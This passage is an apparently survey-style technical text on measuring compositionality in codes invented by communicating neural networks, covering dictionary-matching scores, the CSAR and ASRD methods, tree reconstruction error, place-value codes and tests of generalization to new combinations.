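The speaker saw a set of objects that fitted a description, such as "red triangle", and the listener had to identify all the candidates that fitted it. When there were 50 concepts and each description contained only one, a speaker trained with Gumbel-Softmax used only 18 symbols. The listener was 86 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but the matching score was 0.38 and more than half the concepts had no symbol. When the speaker's symbols were short binary strings, the listener's accuracy was 92 percent and the matching score was 0.73. Topsim was nevertheless higher for the Gumbel-Softmax code,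 at 0.45, than for the binary code, at 0.07. When descriptions had four concepts, both matching scores fell below 0.25.

The matching also shows why a code scores badly, which topsim can't do. In one run with a very large vocabulary, the listener was 99 percent accurate. But the speaker used 3,899 different symbols in 1,000 messages about 17 concepts, so a one-to-one dictionary could account for only 46 of the 4,000 symbols sent.

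Synonyms lower the score even if the code is otherwise perfect. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *CtD* gave the speaker 20 symbols for ten digits. The listener was right 99.9 percent of the time, but context independence and concept-best-matching were both 0.665, because most digits had more than one symbol. A dictionary that allowed two symbols for the same digit would have decoded almost every message.

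### Finding pieces longer than one symbol

Both scores assume that a word is a single symbol. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, drop this assumption. A morpheme is the smallest meaningful piece of a language, such as "-ed" for the past tense. Their algorithm, CSAR (count, select, ablate, repeat), searches for the pieces and their meanings at the same time:

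1. List every unbroken string of symbols that occurs in a message, and every subset of the concepts that a message conveys.
2. For each string and subset, compute the mutual information between the presence of one and the presence of the other across all messages.
3. Add the pair with the highest value to the dictionary.
4. Delete that pair wherever the string and the meaning occur together, then recompute the values and repeat.

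Suppose the messages s, st and ct describe a square, a crossed square and a crossed circle. After the algorithm pairs t with "crossed" and deletes both, the remaining messages are s, s and c, which describe a square, a square and a circle. A pair's value can't rise after a deletion, which prevents new coincidental pairings among what is left.

Nobody knows the true morphemes of an invented code, so Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on artificial languages they had generated with synonyms, ambiguous words, meaningless symbols and other complications. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of proposed morphemes that are correct with the share of true morphemes found. CSAR scored 0.79 and IBM Model 1 scored 0.38 when only exact matches counted. With partial credit, the scores were 0.90 and 0.72. IBM Model 1 tended to propose too many morphemes, while most of CSAR's errors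 were morphemes that were correct except for an extra or missing symbol or concept.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because IBM Model 1 is designed to align words that are already separated. It still suggests that context independence could be misleading for codes whose words are several symbols long.

CSAR also gave sensible results on human language. It matched "stop sign" as a unit to stop signs in photographs, and "Member States" to the German "Mitgliedstaaten". But it also matched "sink" to toothbrushes, presumably because sinks and toothbrushes often appear in the same photographs. The method can't distinguish a word's meaning from other things that usually occur with that meaning.

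Boldt and Mortensen then applied CSAR to invented codes. In one game, objects had four attributes with four values each, and the speaker could send up to ten symbols. Sixteen words, one for each value, would have been enough, but CSAR found 223 pieces, which on average were about three symbols long and conveyed 1.37 values. Synonyms were more common than forms with several meanings, which makes sense because only ambiguity reduces the networks' reward.

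In a second game, which used images and concepts, many of the pieces look plausible. For example, "7 7" meant "not blue", and "6 12 6 12" meant "green or yellow". But the symbol 32 appears in the dictionary as "circle", "rectangle", "triangle" and "ellipse". The symbol may mean only that the concept involves a shape, or some of the entries may be errors.

Boldt and Mortensen take the small size of the meanings as a sign of some compositionality, though they found no clear relation between meaning size and topsim. CSAR would produce a dictionary even for an arbitrary code, so a long list of pieces isn't by itself evidence of structure. Running CSAR on shuffled messages would show how many pieces to expect by chance and how strong they would be.

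CSAR is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier choice, so one wrong pair can lead to errors in later ones. It does worst when messages are few, strings overlap or single words combine several meanings, all of which are common in invented codes.

### Patterns across several positions

Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) still uses positions, but it doesn't require each one to have its own attribute. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, describe four steps:

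1. Group the messages by the value of one attribute, such as all messages about red objects.
2. Within each group, find the positions that hold the same symbol in every message.
3. If several positions vary together, treat them as one pattern.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in all groups, since they distinguish nothing.

The output is a list of patterns and the properties that go with them. The properties can include "hyperattributes", which the researcher derives from the basic attributes. One example is whether both shapes in an image are filled.

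In one experiment, each image showed two shapes in one of four spatial relations. The speakers' messages were ten symbols long, but with one way of processing the images, seven of the ten positions never changed. ASRD found that the symbol 10 in all three remaining positions meant that the shapes were different and both filled, but did not indicate which was the square and which the circle. A search for the names of individual shapes would have missed this. No pattern conveyed the spatial relation, which may help explain why the listeners were right only 24 percent of the time.

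With photographs of people, animals and round objects, accuracy was about 95 percent and topsim was close to zero. ASRD found between 12 and 25 patterns per speaker, more than the 6 to 10 for the shapes. But for at least one speaker, each pattern filled every position that varied, and one pattern meant "skateboarding". As Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge, this code gives meanings to whole messages, so the number of patterns doesn't measure compositionality.

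The second step is also strict. If a speaker uses two symbols for the same value, the position is no longer constant and ASRD finds no rule there, although a per-position decoder would learn both symbols. To limit this problem, the researchers discarded any message that made up less than 15 percent of a speaker's messages for the same combination of shapes and relation.

### Capone's experiment with grid transformations

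The methods so far have been applied to messages that describe objects or simple tasks. In Capone's game, the speaker infers a rule for transforming coloured grids from two to four worked examples, then has to convey it in eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32. The executor receives the message but never sees the examples.

Capone trained some speakers from reward alone, with REINFORCE, and others from the executor's errors, with the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax.

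One set of experiments used families of rules from ARC-1, a collection of grid puzzles. The table gives the results for 239 families, in percent. Exact lookup identifies a family only from an identical message, while nearest-neighbour decoding uses the most similar message.

| | Reward-trained | Gradient-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | 9 | 22 |
| Nearest neighbour | 9 | 42 |
| Chance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
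| Episodes with the family's most common message | 76 | 25 |

The last row shows the reason for the difference. The reward-trained speaker usually sent the same message for a given family, so looking for similar messages didn't help. But it used only about 50 messages for all 239 families, so even if it had been perfectly consistent, a decoder that gave one answer per message could have identified only about 50 families, or 21 percent.

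The gradient-trained speaker rarely repeated a message exactly. Exact lookup treats a message with one changed symbol as completely new, so it misses much of the information in this speaker's messages. Capone compares the reward code to a set of labels and the gradient code to a map on which each family has its own region.

Lengthening the reward-trained speaker's messages from 8 symbols to 16 left decoding at 9 to 10 percent, and with a vocabulary of 128 it fell to between 4 and 8 percent. The limit therefore seems to come from learning by reward, not from a lack of available messages.

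A second set of experiments used 30 basic operations, such as rotating a grid, recolouring it or letting its contents fall to one side. Capone trained networks on single operations and on sequences of two or three, then tested them on new three-step sequences. A sequence counted as new only if no training rule produced the same transformation, even after rotation, reflection or a change of colours.

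The executor got the whole grid right in 19.1 percent of these tests with the gradient code and 15.8 percent with the best-trained reward codes. Replacing the symbols with unrestricted lists of numbers gave 19.2 percent, so using symbols lowered accuracy very little.

Yet positional disentanglement was near zero for both codes, and the speakers did not build messages for sequences out of their messages for single operations. A message for a two-step rule contained the usual message for one of its steps only 4 percent of the time in the code trained with reward and 2 percent in the code trained with gradients, compared with about 1 percent by chance. The codes conveyed new combinations in some way that neither measure captures.

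How often a decoder could identify the rule from the message was a better predictor of the executor's success, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 50 reward-trained runs. The variety of the messages mattered less. One change to the reward roughly doubled the number of different messages for the 30 operations, but decoders could still identify only 10 to 11 percent of the new rules, and the executor solved 1.9 percent.

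The correlation doesn't mean that decodability is all that matters. Many of the 50 runs had failed badly, with the speaker sending almost the same message for every rule, and any measure of information would separate those from the successful runs. Capone also describes six more runs whose messages were about as informative as those in successful runs, but whose executors did much worse, probably because they had trained on noisier messages. Including these six lowered the correlation to 0.89.

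The ARC-1 results show most directly that a decoding score depends on both the code and the decoder. The messages were the same in both tests, yet the gradient code's lead over the reward code was 13 percentage points with one decoder and 33 with the other. A high score on new messages, well above the score for shuffled ones, shows that the messages contain the information and that this decoder can extract it. A low score may mean only that the decoder can't detect the kind of regularity the messages have, so a paper that reports a low score should also say which kinds the decoder could and couldn't have found.

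### Concepts chosen in advance

Every dictionary described here depends on meanings that a researcher supplied. If the researcher lists only "red" and "circle", the method can match a symbol to "red" but not to "has a sharp corner on the left". One could therefore object that these methods find human concepts only because they can't find anything else.

The researchers largely accept this limit. Boldt and Mortensen state that CSAR assumes someone has already broken the meanings into parts, and that discovering meanings in raw data is a different problem. They add that a set of concepts can't represent relations between them. For example, "a red circle above a blue square" and "a blue circle above a red square" would have the same set. Carmeli and colleagues limit their method to data with known descriptions, but point out that the networks don't need those descriptions during training. They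 define a compositional code as one whose symbols map to human concepts, so a code with unfamiliar concepts doesn't count as compositional.

In *CtD*, the researchers' concepts also shape the code. During the first stage of training, the speaker sees groups of objects that share exactly one concept, such as several blue shapes, and the vocabulary has as many symbols as there are concepts. The perfect scores show that networks can learn and combine a given set of concepts, but the paper leaves to future work whether networks would choose the same set on their own.

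ASRD's hyperattributes partly solve this problem, because they let a researcher add properties that the networks might use. On the modular language, ASRD would find no rules for a or b, but it would find one for every value of a − b and a + b if the researcher thought to include them. As with any search over descriptions, the researcher also has to try the same list on shuffled messages. Vanderplaetse and colleagues note that choosing good properties is trivial for drawings of simple shapes and much harder for photographs.

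Capone's decoders require only a label for each whole rule, not a list of its parts, so they can show that a message identifies a rule even if the code divides up the rules in an unfamiliar way. The reward code seems to have done this, since its groups of rules had little to do with how people describe the same rules in English. However, these decoders don't produce a dictionary or show what any individual symbol means.

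The objection is therefore strongest against negative results. When a dictionary predicts new messages much better than a shuffled baseline does, its concepts are recoverable from the code, even if the networks also use others. A low score is harder to interpret. *CtD* includes a test with images similar to QR codes, which encode five ordinary attributes in patterns of black and white squares. Listeners were right 95 to 98 percent of the time, but the matching score was only 0.17. The score could be low because the speaker described patterns in the squares that match none of the 50 listed concepts, or because it gave whole images their own messages.

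## Codes that follow rules but score low

The modular language follows a one-line rule, but it scores no better than a random code on most of the measures described so far. Other regular codes also score low. In some, one symbol changes how the listener should read another. In others, each part of the object affects many positions at once, or the speaker uses many synonyms.

### When one part changes another

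A code is trivially compositional if each part of a message adds its meaning independently of the other parts. For example, "red circle" describes anything that is both red and a circle. It is non-trivially compositional if one part changes the meaning of another. The word "not" describes no set of objects by itself, but it turns "red" into a description of everything that isn't red.

*Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2020) illustrates the difference with monkey calls. On one disputed analysis, titi monkeys have one call for serious threats that aren't on the ground and another for anything noteworthy, and a sequence of calls means only that each call applies in turn. Campbell's monkeys call "hok" for eagles and "krak" as a general alert, and they can signal a weaker threat by adding "-oo" to either call, though the suffix reports nothing alone.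 English adjectives can work like the suffix. If Jakub is a skillful climber and a cook, he may still be a terrible cook, so what "skillful" means depends on the noun.

Steinert-Threlkeld proves that the usual games never require a non-trivially compositional language, the only kind that can have words like "not" and "most". The proof assumes that the set of objects is fixed, all messages have the same length and the listener always recovers the object. It defines the meaning of a symbol in a given position as the set of all objects whose messages have that symbol there. The listener can then interpret any message by intersecting these sets, which makes the language trivially compositional. The intersection contains only one object, because the listener couldn't always recover the right object if two had the same message.

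In the modular language, for example, a 4 in first position fits the objects (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 0), while a 0 in second position fits (0, 0), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Only (2, 3) fits both. But the proof applies equally to the arbitrary language, whose symbols stand for random collections of objects, so trivial compositionality in this broad sense is not evidence of useful structure.

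Steinert-Threlkeld then designed a game in which the set of objects changes every round. The objects differ in properties such as size and shade, and the target always has the highest or lowest value of some property. A speaker with two symbols could use one to name the property and the other to mean "most" or "least". With two properties, ordinary networks succeeded 98.5 percent of the time, but neither of their symbols took on either role. For instance, the messages for the largest and smallest objects differed in both positions. The two roles could emerge when the listener was built to choose one property to attend to before picking an object.

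### Nine test languages

Korbak and colleagues tested how well seven scores recognise non-trivial codes. They wrote nine languages for objects with a colour and a shape, six of which they class as non-trivially compositional. The table shows sample messages from four of these six and from the trivially compositional one.

| Language | Rule | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
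| Trivial | One symbol for the colour, another for the shape | h f | h i | j f |
| Order-sensitive | The same, but colours and shapes share symbols | d d | d a | c d |
| Entangled | Difference and sum of the colour and shape numbers, with wraparound | i i | j d | d d |
| Rotated | Difference and sum, without wraparound | d i | e f | b f |
| Diagonal | Sum, then place among the objects with that sum | d d | j j | j d |

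The negation language has only two shapes. It uses x for a box and !x for a circle, so a blue box is "ax" and a blue circle is "a!x". In the context-sensitive language, the speaker also learns whether the colour, the shape or both matter, and describes the same blue box as "e", "c" or "ec". The last two languages assign messages at random.

Topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence and conflict count rated only the simplest non-trivial languages, such as the negation and order-sensitive ones, as compositional. They gave low scores to the entangled, rotated, diagonal and context-sensitive languages, except that conflict count was undefined for the context-sensitive one. The sixth score, a new listener's accuracy on held-out objects, was low for every non-trivial language except the order-sensitive one. Only tree reconstruction error, which is based on rebuilding each message from its parts,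 rated all six languages as compositional.

The successes are less impressive than they look. The order-sensitive language is the slot language with more values, so it scores perfectly on posdis and zero on bosdis. In the negation language, "!x" could equally be a two-symbol word for "circle", because the exclamation mark only ever appears with x. A metric can therefore do well on this language without detecting negation. A stronger test would let the speaker negate several words.

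Korbak and colleagues also use "non-trivial" more broadly than Steinert-Threlkeld's proof allows. They call the entangled language non-trivial because each symbol depends on both colour and shape. But its sample messages have a fixed length and are all different, so a listener could interpret them by intersection. The language therefore counts as trivial if a symbol may stand for any set of objects, but not if it must stand for a particular colour or shape.

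### A place-value code

Sometimes a code can't give each attribute its own positions because the messages are too short. If each object has three letters and each letter takes one of six values, there are 6³ = 216 objects. Eight binary symbols allow 256 messages, enough for every object to have its own. But telling six values apart takes three binary symbols, so separate blocks for the three letters would need nine symbols.

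A place-value code fits. The speaker numbers the values of each letter from 0 to 5, treats the three letters as digits of a number in base six, and writes that number in binary:

n = 36d₁ + 6d₂ + d₃.

The object (3, 5, 4) becomes 108 + 30 + 4 = 142, which is 10001110 in binary. The listener reverses the calculation. Anand and colleagues studied a pair of language models that invented a code of this kind.

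The rule is short, but a test that checks one position at a time barely detects it. The lowest bit shows whether n is odd. Since 36d₁ and 6d₂ are always even, this depends only on the last letter. Half of that letter's six values are odd, so the lowest bit carries exactly 1 bit of information about the last letter and none about the others.

The next bit depends on the remainder when n is divided by 4. The first letter has no effect, because 36 is a multiple of 4, and the bit equals

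(d₂ + ⌊d₃/2⌋) mod 2,

where ⌊d₃/2⌋ is half of d₃, rounded down. If d₂ is even, the bit is 1 only when d₃ is 2 or 3, which is a third of the time. If d₂ is odd, it is 1 two thirds of the time. The bit therefore carries

1 − H(⅓) ≈ 1 − 0.918 ≈ 0.08 bits

about the middle letter, where H(⅓) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. It carries nothing about the last letter, because for any given d₃ half the values of d₂ make the bit 0 and half make it 1.

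Yet the listener needs this bit. Without it, the listener couldn't distinguish 140 from 142, or object (3, 5, 2) from object (3, 5, 4). The 216 objects would fall into 108 such pairs, and the listener would have to guess between two objects every time. The symbol therefore provides a full bit of information to a listener that already has the other seven.

According to Anand and colleagues, the perfect place-value code has a posdis of only 0.329 and a topsim of 0.183. Topsim is low partly because a small change in the object can alter the whole message. For example, the object (3, 3, 1) is number 127, or 01111111, while (3, 3, 2) is 128, or 10000000. By comparison, a perfect block code in their easier game has a topsim of about 0.5.

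A per-position decoder fails as well. It would use only the lowest bit to decode the last letter, because every other bit carries more information about another letter. Knowing whether the last letter is odd or even leaves three possible values, so the decoder can decode it correctly at most a third of the time.

Anand and colleagues instead wrote a test for place-value codes. It fits a number to each letter value, reads each message as a binary number, and counts how often the object's number and the message's number agree, apart from a constant offset. The test tries eight versions of the rule, because the object and the message could each start from either end and either symbol could mean 1. A high score shows that the speaker follows a place-value rule, but a speaker with a low score may still follow some other rule.

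### Synonyms, homonyms and free word order

Ordinary languages also break the pattern of one symbol per value and one position per attribute. English has synonyms such as "loves" and "adores", and homonyms such as "bank". "Went" expresses an action and a tense without a separate part for each, where a more regular language would have "goed". Basque allows several word orders for the same sentence. People still easily understand new sentences in these languages.

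In a 2023 paper, reprinted in *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin and Smith argue that the same kinds of variation hide the structure of invented codes. For example, varying the order of the symbols lowered the posdis of Chaabouni and colleagues' third miniature language, even though each symbol has a single meaning.

Conklin and Smith measure four kinds of variation, each from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for a maximally variable one. All four start from the probability of each symbol at each position, given one value of one attribute. For synonymy, they take the entropy of the symbol s_p at each position p and keep the lowest. For a value v and an alphabet of V symbols,

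synonymy(v) = min_p H(s_p | v) / log V.

They then average over all values. For homonymy, they reverse the calculation and measure how uncertain the value is, given the symbol. For word-order freedom, they average the entropies over all values of an attribute before choosing the position with the lowest average. Entanglement compares these averages between attributes and is high when two attributes affect the same positions.

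Their speakers used messages of up to six letters to describe 15,625 simple sentences, each with one of 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. The table compares their smallest and largest networks, each averaged over 20 runs, with the slot and modular languages.

| Measure | Slot | Modular | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Homonymy | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
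| Word-order freedom | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Entanglement | 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Posdis | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Topsim | 1 | −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Listeners scored about 98 percent on new sentences similar to the training sentences, and between 73 and 82 percent on a harder set that combined familiar words in less familiar ways. Conklin and Smith conclude that the codes must be compositional and that their low posdis and topsim scores reflect variation. Smaller networks produced more regular codes, which Conklin and Smith link to the theory that limited memory makes human languages more regular.

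The small-network run with the freest word order, when examined closely, gives the strongest support for their view. Its messages tended to put the verb at the start, the subject in the middle and the object at the end, although individual words varied. This looks like a slot code with many exceptions.

The four scores alone are weaker evidence. The modular language has no synonyms or free word order in the usual sense, yet it gets the maximum on all four, as a large random code would. A high score could therefore come from either an ordinary language with a lot of variation or a code with an unfamiliar rule. Conklin and Smith also treat success on new sentences as proof of compositionality. By that standard, the modular and place-value codes would also count as compositional if the listener could learn to apply their rules to new objects.

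Word-order freedom also partly measures synonymy. Suppose the slot language had two randomly chosen symbols for each value of a, and ten symbols in all. Its word order would still be fixed, but its synonymy and freedom would both be 0.15. Freedom can never be lower than synonymy, because the lowest average entropy can't be less than the average of the lowest entropies. In the trained networks, freedom was only 0.03 higher than synonymy, so these averages are little evidence that word order was free.

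Later studies have used the measures for the reason Conklin and Smith give. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which compares codes from people and language models, adds synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom to topsim. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) applies all four of Conklin and Smith's measures to its training methods and finds no clear trend across two datasets, apart from a small fall in entanglement with one method.

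### Rebuilding messages from their parts

Instead of looking for an attribute in each position, a researcher can ask whether some rule builds whole messages from parts. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this question into a score, tree reconstruction error. The name comes from the tree that describes how an object is put together, such as a red circle next to a blue square. The method works as follows:

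1. Choose a rule, written *, for combining two parts, and a way to measure the distance between messages.
2. Give each attribute value an adjustable list of numbers, such as η_red and η_circle.
3. Predict the message for a red circle as η_red * η_circle, and apply the rule repeatedly for more complex objects.
4. Adjust the numbers until the predictions are as close as possible to the speaker's real messages.
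5. Report the average distance that remains.

An error of zero means the rule reproduces every message exactly. In the slot language, the numbers for a = 2 could represent a 2 in first position, and the numbers for b = 3 could represent a 3 in second position. Adding them gives the message 2 3. A few exceptions raise the error only slightly, so a low error can also indicate a mostly compositional code.

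As a check, Andreas applied the method to lists of numbers that a language-processing system had learned for English phrases. Phrases such as "polo shirt" and "application form" had low errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had high ones. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower errors, although the correlation was modest (−0.34).

A code can have a low error and still be useless. If the speaker sends the same message for every object, the parts can reproduce it perfectly, but the listener can't tell the objects apart. Across 100 trained pairs, Andreas found that low errors more often came with poor communication, even though they also correlated with a smaller drop in reward on new objects. The score therefore has to be read together with the listener's accuracy. A low error also doesn't guarantee a high topsim, because very different objects may share a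 message.

Mu and Goodman developed a related method, approximate compositional reconstruction, in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*. Their speakers described whole sets of objects, so they had separate messages for "red", "triangle" and "red and triangle". The method can therefore use real messages as the parts, whereas Andreas has to infer them.

For each basic concept, Mu and Goodman trained a small network to imitate the speaker's messages. They then trained another network for each logical operation. The one for "and", for example, received a message for "red" and a message for "triangle" and learned to produce the speaker's message for "red and triangle". They used these networks to write messages for held-out combinations and gave these messages to the original listener. The table shows the listener's accuracy in percent. In the shared game, the speaker and listener saw the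 same objects, while in the separate game they saw different examples of the same concept.

| Message for a held-out combination | Shared game | Separate game |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own | 86 | 84 |
| Rebuilt from parts | 65 | 70 |
| The speaker's message for the most similar concept | 56 | 56 |
| A random message from the speaker | 50 | 50 |

The rebuilt messages scored well above the baselines, so the codes had some structure that carried over to new combinations. But they scored 21 and 14 points below the speaker's own messages. Mu and Goodman point out that the codes may have been only partly compositional, or their method may have missed the right rule.

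The learned operations also did not resemble "and" in human language. One speaker's message for "yellow and triangle" used symbols from both parts, but its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". The reconstruction network imitated both messages better than the baselines did.

### A free enough rule fits any code

Frege's principle is too broad to be a test because a lookup table counts as a rule of combination, and both methods face the same problem. Andreas points out that one can define η_red * η_circle as whatever message the speaker sends for a red circle, which makes the error zero even for the arbitrary language. Andreas concludes that "some pre-commitment to a restricted composition function is essentially inevitable".

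Korbak and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. When they used a neural network with 50 hidden units as the rule, the error was low even for the random languages. The context-sensitive language scored poorly under the same rule, even though it has structure.

Andreas restricts the rule to the linear form Aη + Bη′, where A and B are adjustable tables of numbers that apply to every combination. Korbak and colleagues use the same form in their main comparison. Each part raises or lowers the score of every possible symbol by an amount that doesn't depend on the other part, and the rule predicts the symbol with the highest total.

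This restriction excludes lookup tables, but it also excludes some simple rules. In a code that sends a − b without wraparound, the score for symbol k can be 2ka − 2kb − k², which is highest when k equals a − b. One term depends only on a and another only on b, so a linear rule fits this code perfectly. The sample messages of the entangled language use nine different symbols for the nine differences from −4 to 4, so a linear rule fits them too.

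The modular language has only five symbols, so −4 and 1 share one. The linear rule can do no better than guess here, because each value of a occurs exactly once with every first symbol, and so does each value of b. Averaged over the 25 objects, the correct symbol's score therefore always equals the average score of all five symbols, however the method adjusts its numbers. The error is lowest when all five symbols score equally, and it is then log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per position. Tree reconstruction error with a linear rule would thus rate the modular language below the arbitrary one, where the rule can exploit coincidences.

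Mu and Goodman put few restrictions on the form of the rule, so their method can find rules that no researcher anticipated. However, the result may be a network as hard to understand as the code itself. To guard against lookup tables, they test the rule on held-out combinations, for which a table has no entry.

Another option is to penalize a rule for its complexity. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) measures the length of the rule's shortest description, which for a lookup table grows with every combination it has to list. On artificial codes, the resulting score fell as the table or grammar behind the code grew more complex, while topsim followed the same pattern only loosely.

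The saving is large even in the 25-object world. Picking out one of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ one-to-one codes takes about 84 bits, compared with about 15 for one of the 28,800 slot codes. The modular language could also be described in one line, but the length of that line depends on which operations the researcher's notation includes. If the notation has no symbol for arithmetic with wraparound, the description must first define the operation, and in a world this small the definition could use up much of the saving.

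### Rules that networks learn and people miss

The choice of notation matters because networks may find different rules simple than people do. Perkins tested this in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*. The starting point was a language that gives each attribute value a short word and joins the words in a fixed order. Perkins then disguised it in four ways:

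- **Permuted:** the same reordering of symbols applies to every message, so the letters of different words mix.
- **Projected:** a fixed random matrix transforms the whole message, and the highest number at each position determines the new symbol.
- **Cumulative:** each symbol becomes the sum of itself and all earlier symbols, with wraparound. With four symbols, 1 2 0 3 becomes 1 3 3 2.
- **Shuffled words:** the words stay intact, but the value of the last attribute determines their order.

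Topsim, posdis, bosdis and two other scores were low for all of these languages except the permuted one. But networks could learn most of them much faster than a random code. The table shows how long three kinds of speaker network took to learn each language, as a multiple of the time for the original. An LSTM is a recurrent network, while the feedforward network produces all the symbols at once. The last column gives the accuracy of human volunteers on combinations they had not seen. Their words were English abbreviations such as "grn" and "tri".

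| Language | One-layer LSTM | Two-layer LSTM | Two-layer feedforward network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Projected | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4% |
| Cumulative | 7.0 | 4.6 | over 20 | 2% |
| Shuffled words | 1.6 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 70% |
| Random | over 20 | over 20 | over 20 | not tested |

The permuted language shows the difference most clearly. It was as easy for a network as the original, but most people couldn't see the words once their letters were mixed. A researcher who inspected such a code by eye could easily conclude that it had no structure.

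The comparison between people and networks isn't quite fair, though. The networks had to reach 80 percent accuracy on messages they were training on, while the volunteers had to work out new combinations. The volunteers also knew English, which helps with intact words but not with scrambled ones. When the words were random strings, the volunteers did badly on every language.

Perkins presents the language with shuffled words as the opposite case, which people understand and networks don't. The results support this only for some networks. The feedforward network took seven times as long to learn this language as the original, but the two-layer LSTM took only 1.4 times as long, which was less than it needed for the projected language that people found almost impossible. How simple a rule is therefore depends on which network is learning it, as well as on whether the learner is a network or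 a person.

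## Whether structure predicts success on new combinations

Someone who knows the words "blue" and "circle" can describe a blue circle without having seen one before. Researchers look for compositional codes largely because they expect them to help speakers and listeners handle new combinations in the same way. They test this by keeping some combinations of values out of training. If they are right, speakers and listeners whose codes have higher posdis or topsim should do better on the held-out combinations. Studies of the relationship between these scores and performance have reported results ranging from no correlation to a correlation above 0.8.

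### How the choice of split changes the test

In the 25-object world, a researcher could hold out (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) and train the networks on the other 20 objects. Every value of each attribute still occurs in four training objects. In the slot language, a listener that reads the positions separately can therefore identify all five new objects, as the per-position decoder does.

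In the arbitrary language, no rule in the training messages covers the new ones. Even a listener that had learned that every object has its own message could only narrow a new message down to the five missing objects and guess correctly one time in five. In the modular language, success depends on whether the listener has learned the arithmetic.

A trained speaker has to pass the test too, because it must produce a usable message for an object it has never seen.

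Most researchers choose the held-out objects at random. If two attributes have 100 values each and a tenth of the 10,000 objects are held out, each value still occurs in training with about 90 of the other attribute's 100 values. Kaszyński instead uses a Latin square like the one above, so that every value has the same number of held-out combinations.

Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, trained networks on about 5,300 of a million objects with six attributes. Nearly every object in the first test was new, but any two values used in training had already occurred together about 65 times, so only the larger combinations were unfamiliar. A second test used objects with one value that never occurred in training, which is a different challenge because nobody can work out the word for an unknown value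 from the words for known ones.

The difficulty of new combinations also depends on which attributes they combine. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested image-recognition networks on held-out pairs of attribute values and found that some pairs of attributes, such as size and height in one dataset, were much harder than others. Some were hard across several datasets and types of network, possibly because of causal interactions between the attributes. Tests that hold out the same share of objects can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

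### Almost no correlation in 141 settings

Chaabouni and colleagues compared the structure of messages with success on new combinations across many versions of the reconstruction game. They varied the number of attributes from two to four, the number of values from 4 to 100, the message length, and the vocabulary size. They usually trained ten pairs of networks per setting, held out a random tenth of the objects, and analysed only pairs that got more than 99.9 percent of training objects right.

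The size of the world mattered most. With two attributes of ten values each, the networks got none of the new combinations right, and smaller networks did no better. With 100 values per attribute, the networks got nearly all of them right. Across all worlds, the number of objects had a rank correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on new combinations. Kottur and colleagues' game had only 64 objects, so its low scores on held-out objects may be partly due to the small world.

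Larger worlds also provide more training examples. To separate the effect of world size from that of training set size, Chaabouni and colleagues took 10,000 objects from worlds with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute, and trained networks on 9,000 of them. Each value was paired with about 90, 64 or 45 others, and accuracy on new combinations was 92.7, 66.7 and 22.8 percent respectively. This suggests that networks need training on each value in many different combinations.

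These messages had three positions and 100 symbols. A single position can't distinguish 140 values, and giving each attribute two positions would take four, so the attributes could have separate positions only in the first world. This may explain part of the drop.

Chaabouni and colleagues then correlated structure with accuracy within each setting, because topsim and bosdis also depend on how many messages are available. Posdis, bosdis or topsim correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings.

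This result makes a strong correlation in most settings very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a moderate one. With ten runs, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the paper's 1 percent threshold. If the true correlation were 0.43 in every setting, only about 6 percent of settings with ten runs would reach significance, or 8 or 9 of the 141. Posdis and topsim were each significant in three settings, and bosdis in one. Settings where every pair fails or every pair succeeds can't show a correlation at all.

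The more convincing evidence comes from one setting with many successful runs. Objects had two attributes with 100 possible values each, and messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Among languages with more than 98 percent accuracy on new combinations, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.4 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64.

### Not necessary, but usually sufficient

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that compositionality isn't necessary for success on new combinations. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and they found several, including the language with a posdis of 0.05 whose listener was right more than 99 percent of the time. But the counterexamples show this only for the kinds of structure that the three scores detect. That language must still have had some regularity that both networks could extend to new objects, since otherwise the listener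 could only have guessed.

They also conclude that positional structure is usually sufficient. Of the languages with a posdis above 0.5, 90 percent reached more than 80 percent accuracy on new combinations. The share was 50 percent for languages with a bosdis above 0.5, and 11 percent for those with a topsim above 0.5.

These shares combine runs from all settings, so they also reflect the size of the world. Topsim tends to be higher when few messages are available, and few messages are enough only for small worlds. Many of the high-topsim languages therefore probably come from worlds where hardly any language worked on new objects. The 90 percent for posdis would mean little if languages with low posdis did about as well in the same worlds, and some of them did in the setting with 100 values per attribute.

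Even a perfect posdis score wouldn't guarantee success on new combinations, because Chaabouni and colleagues calculated the score on training messages. A speaker could use a separate position for each attribute of familiar objects and then send an irregular message for a new one. A listener could also have memorised whole messages and be unable to use their parts.

### Changing the listener's task

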